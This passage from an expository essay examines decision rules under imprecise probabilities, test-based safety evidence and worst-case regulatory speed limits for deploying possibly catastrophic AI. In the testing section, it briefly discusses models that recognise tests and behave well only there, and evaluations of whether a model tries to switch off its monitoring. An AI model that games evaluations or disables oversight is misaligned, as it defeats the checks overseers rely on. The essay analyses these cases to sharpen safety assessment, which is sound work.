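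DiGiovanni answers the natural objection that everybody has to do something by saying that having to choose doesn't create an altruistic reason to choose one way. In DiGiovanni's view, going with a best guess doesn't help either, because an intuition about total consequences is one more piece of evidence, and nobody knows how to weigh it against the rest. We also can't assume that the unknown effects cancel out, because learning of a new one should change what we expect of the others, which breaks the symmetry that the assumption relies on.

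A regulator deciding on one system may understand the consequences better than someone trying to improve the entire future. DiGiovanni accepts that comparisons can be justified in simpler problems, where people understand the mechanisms and have a record of success. People have neither that understanding nor that record with catastrophic AI risk.

### How much information maximality discards

A range of 45 to 65 percent leans towards a pause, but maximality checks only whether the range includes 50 percent, so it would give the same verdict for 49 to 99 percent. The title question of *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?* is about this kind of loss. In the discussion, one person suggests averaging a weather forecaster's low and high figures of 10 and 40 percent to get 25 percent. The reply is that this is an objection to imprecise probabilities, not to maximality. That answers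 someone who wants a single number, but a person can accept the range and still think that 49 to 99 percent favours a pause more strongly than 45 to 65 percent does.

Vinding (2026) develops the complaint in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. If an action's expected value ranges from a tiny loss to a gain of 1,000,000, maximality gives no preference between taking it and doing nothing. An arbitrarily small piece of new evidence could turn the tiny loss into a tiny gain, making the action strictly better. A similarly small change matters in the deployment example. With an upper end of 1.01 percent, maximality still allows a pause, although deploying has an expected gain of 8 at one end of the range and an expected loss of only 0.1 at the other. With an upper end of 0.99 percent, maximality allows only deploying. Γ-minimax switches at the same point, but at 1.01 percent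 it requires a pause, while maximality only allows one.

Vinding prefers a graded comparison. One simple version divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected-value ranges by the sum of half the width of each range. Deploying has an expected gain between −40 and 8, so its midpoint is −16 and its half-width is 24. Pausing has a fixed expected gain of zero, so it is better to a degree of 16/24, or about 0.67.

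The essay was a joint runner-up in a 2026 competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, which Mogensen and DiGiovanni judged together with Jesse Clifton. A judge objected that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse the comparison. Vinding illustrated this with expected gains under four distributions:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
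| Option A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| Option B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| A plus background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B plus background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |

A starts with the better range and ends with the worse one, although the background is the same for both. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable because the choice concerns total outcomes. The same reversal occurs under Γ-minimax and under Hurwicz's rule at every value of α. Maximality avoids it by comparing the options within each distribution. A rule based on the midpoint of the differences also avoids it, and one judge suggested that rule as a better starting point. However, it can rank options in a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

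DiGiovanni mainly doubts that anyone can say which end of a range lies further from zero when both ends are hopelessly vague. Vinding replies that a graded rule would still leave fewer cases undecided than maximality does. Another participant argues that we can know nothing about a distribution beyond whether it belongs to the admissible set, so calling one an outlier makes no sense. Vinding finds it odd that people could tell plausible distributions from implausible ones but make no finer distinctions among the plausible ones.

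Much of the disagreement depends on that last point. If the evidence only shows which distributions are admissible, then treating 5 percent as far-fetched adds information that the evidence doesn't contain. An analyst who does think 5 percent is far-fetched has more information than the range includes and could use it.

### Weights on the distributions

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a way to use such information in 2005, which economists call smooth ambiguity aversion. The decision maker gives each distribution P a weight μ(P), applies a function φ to the action's expected utility under P, and takes the weighted average:

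V(a) = sum over P of μ(P) × φ(expected utility of a under P)

If φ is linear, this is ordinary Bayesian choice. If φ is concave, bad distributions count for more than their weights alone would imply.

Suppose the developer puts a weight of 90 percent on a catastrophe probability of 0.2 percent and 10 percent on a probability of 5 percent. Someone neutral towards ambiguity averages the two expected utilities:

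0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−40) = 3.2

and deploys. Now let φ(u) = −exp(−0.05u). Deploying scores 0.9 × (−0.67) + 0.1 × (−7.39), or about −1.34. Pausing scores −1, which is higher, so this person pauses. They regard deployment as no better than a certain loss of 5.9.

This person would deploy only if the developer reduced the weight on 5 percent from 10 percent to below 4.9 percent. A neutral person would deploy at any weight below 1/6. Under Γ-minimax, the weight is irrelevant as long as 5 percent stays in the set, so evidence that makes this pessimistic figure less plausible without ruling it out doesn't change the decision. That is probably the strongest argument for the smooth rule, since safety research rarely rules out a possibility.

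It also separates what a person believes about the distributions from how much they dislike ambiguity. With the same weights, the choice between deploying and pausing changes when the coefficient in φ passes about 0.023. Two regulators could agree on the weights and differ only in their attitude to ambiguity.

But the rule requires weights for the probabilities in the range, and the range was meant to avoid the need for them. Someone who cannot say whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.2 or 5 percent may be no better able to say that the first figure deserves nine times the weight of the second. If they can, they have to explain why they don't just take the weighted average, which would give 0.68 percent and a decision to deploy.

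### Penalties for distance from a baseline

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent still search for a worst case but give distant distributions less weight. Their paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* adds misspecification to risk and ambiguity as a third kind of uncertainty. A model is misspecified if it gives the wrong probabilities in some unknown way, as a safety analysis would if it left out a route to catastrophe.

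They see a trade-off between relying on best guesses, which can mean ignoring dangers worth considering, and attending only to bad outcomes, which can lead to extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions. In a well-known version of their approach, multiplier preferences, the decision maker scores an action by

max over P of { expected loss under P − θ × KL(P, P₀) }

where P₀ is the baseline distribution, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and θ (theta) is the price of moving away from the baseline. A high θ expresses trust in the baseline.

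With a baseline catastrophe probability of 0.5 percent, deployment gets these scores:

| θ | Probability that gives the worst penalised result | Expected loss there | Penalty | Score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.6% | 25.8 | 20.1 | 5.7 | Pause |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 3.5 | 4.9 | −1.4 | Deploy |
| 2,000 | 0.8% | −1.8 | 1.7 | −3.5 | Deploy |

The choice changes at a θ of about 790. At 1,000, the worst penalised case has a catastrophe probability above break-even, but that probability is far enough from the baseline that the penalty outweighs the expected loss. These probabilities are all below 5 percent, so it does not matter whether the range ends at 5 or 6 percent.

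Multiplier preferences are a special case of variational preferences, which allow any suitable penalty in place of the divergence. Γ-minimax is another special case, with no penalty inside the admissible set and an infinite penalty outside it. A gradual penalty suits an analyst who can't defend a sharp boundary. It helps less when a regulator and a developer disagree about the baseline itself, because a baseline of 1 percent or more leads to a pause however high θ is.

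Hansen and Sargent also argue that acting now is sometimes prudent despite uncertainty, because the losses from waiting to learn more can be too large. This advice supports neither side in a dispute over a pause, since a regulator's restriction and a developer's release are both ways of acting early.

### Higher stakes and wider ranges

Doubling both the benefit and the loss from deployment leaves the break-even probability at 1 percent and doesn't change the Γ-minimax choice. Under multiplier preferences with a θ of 1,000, however, the choice switches from deploying to pausing. The philosopher and economist Brian Hill makes the admissible set itself depend on the stakes.

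In Hill's account, a person has a family of nested ranges. They might be fairly sure that the probability of some failure is between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, and much surer that it is between 0.2 and 5 percent. When the stakes are higher, the person needs more confidence and so uses a wider range. They then apply a rule such as Γ-minimax to that range. With a break-even probability of 1 percent, they go ahead if the failure would only take a website offline for a day, because the narrow range is entirely below 1 percent. If the failure would be a catastrophe, they use the wide range, which extends above 1 percent, and pause.

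This fits the common view that irreversible decisions need better evidence than minor ones. It also reduces the need to choose a single admissible set for every purpose. However, someone has to decide how much confidence to require at each level of stakes, and for human extinction that requirement could make the range so wide that no realistic evidence would permit deployment. A developer could also get around the rule by splitting one release into many small ones and using the narrow range for each. To prevent that, a regulator would have to assess the stakes of the whole programme.

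In the discussion of Vinding's essay, the participant who saw no sense in calling a distribution an outlier made the related complaint that confidence-based theories like Hill's assume structure beyond the set of distributions without justifying it. Hill's supporters could answer that people are plainly surer of some ranges than of others. The complaint is harder to answer for AI catastrophes, because nobody can check whether ranges held with 90 percent confidence are right nine times out of ten.

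A rule can be cautious about outcomes, about probabilities, or about both. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) combines a worst case over a set of distributions with conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst share τ (tau) of outcomes. The method is for machine-learning predictions, and in the paper's experiments it avoided catastrophic decisions with little reduction in average performance. Applied to deployment, conditional value-at-risk lowers the break-even probability from p* to τ × p*. If τ is 50 percent, the developer should deploy only when the probability of catastrophe is below 0.5 percent. If τ is below 20 percent, the developer should pause at every probability from 0.2 to 5 percent, however it handles ambiguity.

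### The verdicts side by side

The table compares the rules for the original range and for a range that stops at 1.5 percent. The smooth rule uses the same φ and the same weights on the two ends as before. The penalised rule uses a baseline of 0.5 percent and no fixed range.

| Rule | Judgement needed beyond the range | 0.2% to 5% | 0.2% to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-minimax | None | Pause | Pause |
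| Minimax regret, no lottery | Which options count, and whose knowledge sets the standard | Pause | Deploy |
| Minimax regret, with a lottery | The same, and whether a lottery is acceptable | Deploy with probability 17% | Deploy with probability 62% |
| Hurwicz | The weight α on the worst case | Deploy if α is below 0.17 | Deploy if α is below 0.62 |
| Maximality or E-admissibility | A reason from outside the rule for picking one action | Either | Either |
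| Smooth ambiguity aversion | Weights on the distributions, and the shape of φ | Pause | Deploy |
| Penalised worst case | The baseline and the price θ | Deploy if θ is above about 790 | The same |
| Confidence-based choice | Nested ranges, and how much confidence the stakes demand | Pause if the stakes demand the whole range | Pause if the stakes demand the whole range |

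## How test results change the range and the decision

The comparison so far assumed a fixed range of probabilities, but a developer can test the system and use the results to narrow the range. This works well for software that fails often enough for testers to observe the failures, and much less well for catastrophes. Some tests widen the range whatever their result, and a Γ-minimax decision maker may then prefer not to see the result.

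### Trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability p in every trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability after n clean trials. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 million.

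The 95 percent confidence means that if the failure probability were above the bound, a clean run this long would happen at most 5 percent of the time. This differs from a 95 percent chance that the failure probability is below the bound, which also depends on how likely the system was to be that safe before testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the two kinds of confidence have very different meanings, although people base decisions on both.

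American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND study calculated that driverless cars would therefore have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they are at least as safe.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testers usually know something about a system before the first trial, but seldom enough to justify a full prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior. Engineers first used the method for systems such as nuclear protection software, where any failure is serious. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended it to driverless cars, which occasionally fail.

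Suppose the assessor can justify 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most ε = 0.0001, but no other claim about the rate. The admissible set then contains every prior that gives a 90 percent probability to rates of at most ε. The assessor wants to claim that the rate is at most 0.001, and looks for the prior in this set that gives the claim the lowest probability after n trials without a failure.

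Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight on each failure rate x by (1 − x)ⁿ, the probability of a clean run at that rate. The worst prior follows in three steps:

1. The first 90 percent of the weight has to lie between 0 and 0.0001, where it supports the claim. A clean run is least likely at the top of this interval, so all of this weight goes to 0.0001.
2. The other 10 percent has to lie above 0.0001. Any of it at or below 0.001 would also support the claim, so it goes above 0.001.
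3. Above 0.001, a clean run is most likely just past the boundary. The 10 percent goes there, where testing does the least to discredit it.

The worst prior therefore has only two points, and the confidence it leaves in the claim is

0.9(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 0.001)ⁿ]

After 3,000 clean trials, this is 0.667/(0.667 + 0.005), or about 99.3 percent. No prior in the set gives a lower figure.

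The number of trials the assessor needs depends heavily on their initial confidence. In the table, the design target for the software is a failure rate of 0.0001, and the target for the car is a fatality rate 1/100 that of human drivers.

| Confidence in the design target before testing | Clean trials for 95% confidence in a rate of at most 0.001 | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence that a car is as safe as a human driver |
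|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | 69 million |
| 10% | 5,710 | 476 million |
| Not used (the 3/n bound) | 3,000 | 275 million |

The starting confidence needs its own evidence. For a car, it might come from a simple subsystem that brings the vehicle to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Zhao, Salako and colleagues would start by asking how many similar systems that passed the same verification later proved free of faults, but frontier AI has no comparable record.

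The method also can't support a claim stricter than the target. If the assessor wanted to show that the failure rate was at most 0.00005, all the prior probability could lie above that figure, and the guaranteed confidence would stay at zero however long the system ran without failing.

### No prior is worst for every question

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe the method as a special case of Γ-minimax with two actions, accepting or rejecting the software. They emphasise that the method is conservative only relative to the question being asked, because the worst prior changes with the question.

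In the example, suppose the assessor has seen 3,000 clean trials and now asks for the probability that the next 1,000 will also be clean. The prior that was worst for the earlier claim gives 90.1 percent. The true worst case is 89.5 percent, from a prior that puts the 10 percent weight at a lower failure rate, about 0.0004. This rate is the worst because a system with a much higher one would probably have failed already, and a system with a much lower one would probably survive the next 1,000 trials. Under this second prior, the claim that the rate is at most 0.001 is certainly true. The gap is small here, but an assessor who reuses one cautious prior for other questions can't be sure it is still cautious.

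Salako and Muhammad's main result gives the exact worst case when the software has failed on some demands and the assessor has stated probabilities for several ranges of failure rates. In one comparison, an assessor wants a 99 percent probability that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor with a uniform prior over all failure rates needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure, while one who accepts only that prior's probabilities for three broad ranges needs 46,861. If the software fails once, the figures rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

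With only two ranges, a single failure cuts the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, and no later run of successes raises it again. Under one prior in the set, every system in the better range is perfect, so a failure rules out that range and leaves only the worse one, which includes systems that almost always fail. Salako and Muhammad answer the complaint that this is too harsh by pointing out that the assessor has given no reason to exclude such a prior.

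A 1997 result concerns what to do after a failure. A team might fix the fault and restart its count of clean trials from zero. It is more cautious to count the failure and assume that the fix changed nothing. AI developers who patch a model after a bad test result and then report only the tests of the patched version are taking the less cautious approach.

A second extension concerns poor records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to override a driverless car. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Suppose the assessor knows only a minimum for the total failure rate, and the monitor fails once. If the log records which kind of failure occurred, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero permanently, because every sufficiently reliable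 monitor might be one that never makes that kind of mistake. If the log only counts failures, a long enough run without failures restores the confidence.

The less detailed log thus supports a stronger claim. The assessor can avoid the permanent loss of confidence by justifying a minimum rate for each kind of failure separately. Without evidence for those minimum rates, a company could make its safety case look better by keeping vaguer incident records.

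### Why clean tests prove less for frontier AI

All these calculations assume independent trials. Tests of an AI model often share a source, a style and an automatic grader, so a fault in any of these could affect thousands of results. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, include doubt about independence in conservative Bayesian inference and find that additional tests without failures can eventually lower confidence in the software.

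A simplified version of their calculation uses the earlier example. Suppose 1 percentage point of the 10 percent weight on unreliable systems goes to a case in which all the trials have the same outcome, so a system that passes the first passes the rest. This could happen if the tests are too easy or the grader misses failures.

| Clean trials | Confidence if trials are independent | Confidence with the 1% doubt |
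|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 3,000 | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | 81.8% |
| 50,000 | Over 99.9% | 37.8% |

A system that fails once in 10,000 trials should fail about three times in 30,000. If it never does, the better explanation is that the tests cannot detect failures. Confidence doesn't collapse this way for a simple system that might contain no faults, because a long run without failures could also mean the system is perfect. Salako and Zhao allow for that possibility with nuclear protection software but not with driverless cars, whose machine-learning components nobody expects to be perfect. The same surely applies to a large language model.

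They also find that a few isolated failures followed by enough successes can support more confidence than no failures at all. The failures are evidence that the tests can detect faults. A developer could get similar evidence by running the same tests on models with planted faults.

A model that recognises tests causes a more direct problem. In the deployment example, let s be the probability that a dangerous system would recognise the tests and behave well in them, and assume that the tests would eventually expose any other dangerous system. Even after unlimited clean testing, the upper end of the range falls only from 5 percent to

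0.05s / (0.95 + 0.05s)

If s is one half, the probability is 2.6 percent, still above the break-even probability of 1 percent. Under Γ-minimax, the developer could deploy only after showing that s is below about 19 percent, which it can't do with more tests of the same kind.

A developer can't safely estimate the probability of catastrophe by deploying repeatedly and counting catastrophes. To bring the 3/n bound on the probability per deployment down to 1 percent, the developer would need 300 comparable deployments without a catastrophe. If the true probability were 1 percent, those deployments would have a 95 percent chance of causing at least one.

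Testers therefore use substitutes, such as whether a model tries to switch off its monitoring in a simulated company. Three million clean runs would show that the model rarely does this in the simulation. Inferring the probability of a real catastrophe from that result takes a further argument, which the 3/n bound doesn't cover. The failure rate also changes with each new version of the model. Zhao, Salako and colleagues let an assessor use evidence about an earlier version if the assessor can justify some belief about how the two failure rates are related, for instance that the new one is probably no higher.

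### An alarm that widens the range

Conservative Bayesian inference applies Bayes' rule separately to each prior in the admissible set and then takes the worst result. This is the usual way to update such a set, but it can leave the decision maker less certain than before, whatever the test result.

Suppose experience with similar systems puts the probability that a system is dangerous at exactly 10 percent. A new test raises an alarm for somewhere between 30 and 90 percent of dangerous systems and between 10 and 50 percent of safe ones. If the two alarm rates are a and b, an alarm changes the probability of danger to

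0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9b)

If the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent before a test, then after an alarm it is 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9b), where a is the probability of an alarm if deployment would cause a catastrophe and b is the probability of an alarm if it would not. With a between 0.3 and 0.9 and b between 0.1 and 0.5, the result is lowest, at 6 percent, when a is 0.3 and b is 0.5, and highest, at 50 percent, when a is 0.9 and b is 0.1. If there is no alarm, 1 − a and 1 − b replace a and b in the formula, and the probability ranges from 1 to 13.5 percent.

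Both ranges contain the original 10 percent and extend well beyond it. Statisticians call this dilation. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) argues that the opposite effect, contraction, should be just as unsettling. In contraction, every possible result narrows the range and excludes some of the same values, so it is puzzling that anyone had to see the result before excluding them.

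Now suppose a safe deployment brings a gain of 12 and a catastrophe a loss of 88, so the break-even probability is 12 percent. Before the test, the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent, deploying has an expected loss of −2, and the Γ-minimax choice is to deploy. The worst-case probability becomes 50 percent after an alarm and 13.5 percent after no alarm. Both are above 12 percent, so the choice is to pause whatever the test result.

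The two worst cases can't both be right. The probability of catastrophe is 50 percent after an alarm only if the test is excellent, and with such a test it falls to 1 percent when there is no alarm. The 13.5 percent probability after no alarm assumes a test that flags safe systems more often than dangerous ones, in which case an alarm lowers the probability to 6 percent. Under any single distribution in the set, the probabilities after the two results, weighted by how likely each result is, average 10 percent. At least one of them is therefore 10 percent or lower, and deploying is the better choice after that result. Under every distribution in the set, pausing after both results has an expected loss of 0, while deploying after both has an expected loss of −2. Uncertainty about the alarm rates therefore can't justify pausing both times.

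### Paying not to know

A Bayesian with a single distribution never has a reason to avoid free information, because they can always act as if they had not seen it. I. J. Good published a proof in 1967, and Frank Ramsey had found the result earlier. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with this result.

In the alarm example, a developer who skips the test deploys and expects to gain 2, while one who sees the result will pause and gain nothing. Anyone who foresees this would give up as much as 2 to avoid seeing the result. A regulator who applied Γ-minimax to the updated range would therefore give developers a reason not to run safety tests.

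The developer could solve this problem by learning more about how well the test works, which could be done by running it on systems already known to be dangerous. If the developer could show that the test catches at least 39 percent of dangerous systems, instead of at least 30 percent, the highest probability of catastrophe after no alarm would fall below 12 percent and deployment could go ahead. If the developer could show that it catches at least 62 percent, an alarm would justify a pause even at the lowest probability in the range, and following the test result would also be the best plan to choose before running the test.

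The developer could instead update by keeping only the distributions that gave the observed result the highest probability. The probability of danger is then 17 percent after an alarm and 8 percent without one, so the developer pauses after an alarm and deploys otherwise. Although these decisions seem sensible, the calculation assumes a different false alarm rate for each result, with the test flagging half of all safe systems if the alarm sounds and only a tenth if it doesn't.

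Averaging over the unknown alarm rates gives a similar answer. If every value in each range is equally likely, the probability of danger is 18 percent after an alarm and 6 percent after none. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, show that using such a convenient prior can be worse than ignoring the observation. In their example, the observation is irrelevant, and a Bayesian with a uniform prior and only four past cases to learn from has an expected loss about 14 percent higher than someone who ignores the observation. The disadvantage disappears with more data, and the Bayesian does much better when the observation is highly informative.

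### Committing to a plan

Another reply is to apply the minimax rule once, before the test, to complete plans for what to do after each result.

| Plan | Lowest expected loss in the set | Highest expected loss in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy whatever the result | −2 | −2 |
| Pause whatever the result | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy only if there is no alarm | −8.8 | 0.8 |
| Deploy only if there is an alarm | −2.8 | 6.8 |

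The minimax plan is to deploy regardless of the test result, and choosing randomly among the plans does no better, whatever the probabilities. A developer who can commit to this plan has no reason to pay to avoid the test and no use for its result.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring an observation is minimax when the decision maker knows the probability of each state but nothing about how the observation relates to it. In their example, a doctor knows how common flu and tuberculosis are among patients and then learns a patient's address. Either disease may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor doesn't know which. The treatment that is best without the address has the same expected loss under every distribution consistent with what the doctor knows. Under one of those distributions the address is unrelated to the disease, so no plan can do better there, and therefore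 no plan has a lower worst-case expected loss.

Keeping to a plan made before the test is harder in practice than in the proof. After an alarm, the regulator would have to approve a system whose probability of danger might be 50 percent. Deploying only if there is no alarm has a worst case 2.8 higher than the plan with the lowest worst case, but might gain 6.8 more if the test is good. Minimax regret favours deploying only if there is no alarm over the other three plans in the table.

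### Rectangular sets

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider looked for sets of priors that never produce this conflict. They require dynamic consistency, which means that if a person will prefer one plan to another whatever they learn, they should prefer it already. In *Recursive multiple-priors* (2003), they prove that people who always choose by their worst prior meet this condition exactly when their set of priors is "rectangular" and they update each prior by Bayes' rule.

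A rectangular set of distributions contains every combination of its members' probabilities of test results and their probabilities of danger after each result. If one distribution in the set puts the probability of an alarm at 54 percent, and another puts the probability of danger after an alarm at 50 percent, the set must also contain a distribution with both probabilities. Epstein and Schneider note that this condition in effect requires the set to be large enough.

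In the alarm example, the probability of an alarm can be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. Combining these figures freely with the two updated ranges gives an overall probability of danger between

0.12 × 6.25% + 0.88 × 1.2% ≈ 1.8%

and

0.54 × 50% + 0.46 × 13.5% ≈ 33%

With this larger set, the Γ-minimax choice is to pause before the test and after either result. These choices no longer conflict, so the developer has no reason to pay to avoid the test. But this consistency requires ignoring the most precise evidence available. The developer knew that the probability of danger was 10 percent, and the larger set includes distributions that contradict this.

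A set is also rectangular only for a particular sequence of observations. If the developer reorders the tests or adds one, the set may need to change, even though nobody has learned anything about the system. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency may sometimes be too restrictive, but argue that a theory without it must explain how a person's earlier and later choices fit together. The same question arises for a regulator who revises speed limits on AI development every year, and for infra-Bayesian agents, which are theoretical AI systems that learn with sets of distributions.

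### Which game the developer is playing

In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern argue that the apparent inconsistency comes from switching between two games. In both, a bookie picks a distribution from the set.

In the first game, the bookie picks a distribution before anyone sees the test result. The minimax plan is the best strategy, and it remains best after the result. In the second game, the bookie picks after seeing the result. The best strategy is then to update every distribution and guard against the worst one, and the decision maker can know this in advance. Seeing the result can leave the decision maker worse off in this game, because the bookie sees it too and may benefit more. When the set of distributions is rectangular, the best strategy for the second game is also a best strategy for the first.

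The developer in the alarm example plays the first game before the test and the second one afterwards. The first game seems to describe an ordinary safety test better, because the alarm rates are facts about the test and the systems that don't change when somebody reads the result. The second would fit if something reacted to the result, for example if attackers read a published test report and then decided whether to misuse the system.

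Grünwald and Halpern's analysis therefore supports deploying even after an alarm, if the set describes what the developer knows. Few regulators would agree, perhaps with reason, because an alarm might make them doubt that the system resembles the earlier ones behind the 10 percent figure. But if an alarm could raise that doubt, the developer should have allowed for it before the test by including probabilities of danger other than 10 percent. If the wider range extended above 12 percent, Γ-minimax would have favoured a pause even without the test.

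## Limits on the speed of AI development that hold in the worst case

A regulator of AI development has to make decisions over several years, while developers keep learning about their systems and usually know more than the regulator does. Several economists have looked for rules that a regulator could announce in advance and that would give the best worst-case guarantee. In some of their models, the worst case is taken over what a developer might learn, and in another, over how much safety research reduces the danger. None of the models includes a range of probabilities that the technology is dangerous at all.

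### A quota for a firm that knows more than its regulator

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a firm that develops a technology step by step and can't undo what it has developed. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the firm and its regulator initially agree on the probability that it is harmful. The firm learns more as it develops the technology and can stop at any point. It always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would with the same beliefs, for example because other people bear part of the harm.

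The set contains every way the firm's beliefs could change, from learning nothing to discovering the truth at once. The only restriction is that its possible later beliefs must average out to the shared prior probability of harm, as they do for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule. That prior is the same for every learning process in the set.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that a fixed tax with a hard quota gives the best guarantee over this set. The firm pays a fee to take part and no further tax, and it may develop the technology only up to the quota.

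Suppose the technology has a 90 percent chance of being beneficial. If it is beneficial, the firm and society each gain l from l units of development. If it is harmful, the firm loses l and society loses l + l². Society's expected gain is then 0.8l − 0.1l², which peaks at 1.6 when l is 4. The firm's expected gain is 0.8l, which keeps rising with l, so without regulation the firm would never stop development.

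A regulator who cares only about society's gain should set the quota at 4. The argument has two parts:

1. The firm might learn nothing. The regulator then can't do better than the best level under the prior, so no rule can guarantee more than 1.6.
2. A quota of 4 does guarantee 1.6. If the firm stops early, it has become pessimistic, and a regulator with the same information would also want it to stop. Anything the firm learns can therefore only help society.

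The regulator in the 2024 model also counts the tax revenue as a benefit, which would raise the quota in this example to 8. Counting revenue is reasonable for an ordinary technology, but no amount of it could make up for human extinction.

A tax on each unit of development is a poor substitute for the quota. With a tax of 0.85 per unit, a firm that learned nothing new would stop immediately, because it would need to be 92.5 percent sure that the technology was beneficial to continue. But if the technology passes a test that exposes 28 percent of harmful technologies, the firm's confidence rises to 92.6 percent and it continues without limit. By 100 units, society's expected loss is about 555, even after counting the tax revenue.

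Koh and Sanguanmoo show that when there is no quota, the worst learning processes generally have this form, in which bad news arrives occasionally and its absence makes the firm just optimistic enough to continue. They consider this natural for technologies with rare and extreme harms, since every year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. Advanced AI is a good example of such a technology.

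The quota still gives the best guarantee if the regulator doesn't know the firm's payoffs or how much it costs the firm to learn. If the regulator learns too, the quota should change with the regulator's beliefs. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the rule to regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products within set limits. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

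However, the guarantee is only as reliable as the prior. In the example, the quota would be 9 units if the probability of harm were 5 percent and 1.5 units if it were 20 percent. A regulator who could justify only the range from 5 to 20 percent would need a further rule to choose a quota, and Γ-minimax would give 1.5 units.

### From a quota to a speed limit

In the 2024 model, the firm learns only by developing the technology further. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting. Its model also lets the two kinds of learning depend on each other, because some dangers may become visible only after many people have used a system for a long time.

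The set now includes every information process under which the firm knows at least as much as the regulator at each date and level of development, and every firm whose payoff is an increasing convex function of society's payoff. Convexity here means roughly that the firm weighs gains more heavily than society does, or harms less heavily. The prior is again a single probability that the firm and the regulator share.

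An adaptive speed limit is a series of caps, one for each date, up to which the firm can freely develop the technology. Each cap may depend on anything the regulator has learned by that date. Because the model treats development as irreversible, bad news can stop the caps from rising but can't lower them. That assumption is too strict for an AI model that a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw, but about right for one whose weights it has published. To find the best caps, the regulator works out how fast they would develop the technology if they controlled it directly and had only their own information.

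Take the earlier numbers again, with gains and losses now arising in each of two periods and a technical maximum of 10 units. If the regulator expects to learn nothing, the cap is 4 in both periods. Now suppose the regulator will find out after the first period whether the technology is harmful. If it is safe, the cap can rise to 10. If it is harmful, society has to live with the first-period level for another period. Ignoring discounting, society's expected gain over both periods is

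9 + 0.7l − 0.2l²

where l is the first-period level. This is highest at 1.75, so the prospect of learning more cuts the first cap by more than half.

By Theorem 1, this speed limit gives the best guarantee over every learning process and every type of firm in the set. As before, no rule can guarantee more than direct control would achieve, because the firm might know no more than the regulator. The harder part of the proof concerns a firm that stays below the cap, giving up gains today to keep the option of staying at a low level if bad news comes later. Since society is at least as averse to harm as the firm is, if that option is worth the lost gains to the firm, it is worth them to society too.

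Koh and Sanguanmoo also cover the case in which waiting allows time to make the technology safer, for example through safety research. The rule has the same form but different caps. They leave open who should set the caps, how high they should be and how to enforce them. With hindsight, they regard the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments as premature. Their theorems neither support nor undermine that view, because the height of the caps depends entirely on the prior and the payoffs chosen for the model.

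### Why a regulator would keep to the speed limit

An announced rule is worth little if the regulator will later want to change it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no other rule from then on would be at least as good for society in every case in the set and better in some. A rule can fail this test because the firm speeds up or slows down to influence the next rule, because the regulator has since excluded the cases that justified it, or because the regulator no longer wants to enforce it once the technology has advanced.

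Theorem 2 states that if there are finitely many possible technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee. Any other rule with the same guarantee must have the same caps. It can't charge the firm more for reaching the cap than for stopping short of it, but it could reward the firm for reaching it, perhaps by refunding a licence fee.

Such a refund doesn't reduce the guarantee at the outset, but it might later lead a firm with bad news to continue just to collect the money. The regulator would then want to replace the refund with a flat charge, which has the same worst case and lets that firm stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this argument backwards from the last date, removing every such reward. Only the caps remain, perhaps with a constant charge below them that doesn't affect anyone's choices.

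The regulator avoids the conflict in the alarm example, where the worst distribution changed with the test result. It updates a single prior, and the guarantee always rests on the same worst case, in which the firm has no extra information. A regulator with a range of priors could face the same conflict.

### Promising a ceiling and a deadline together

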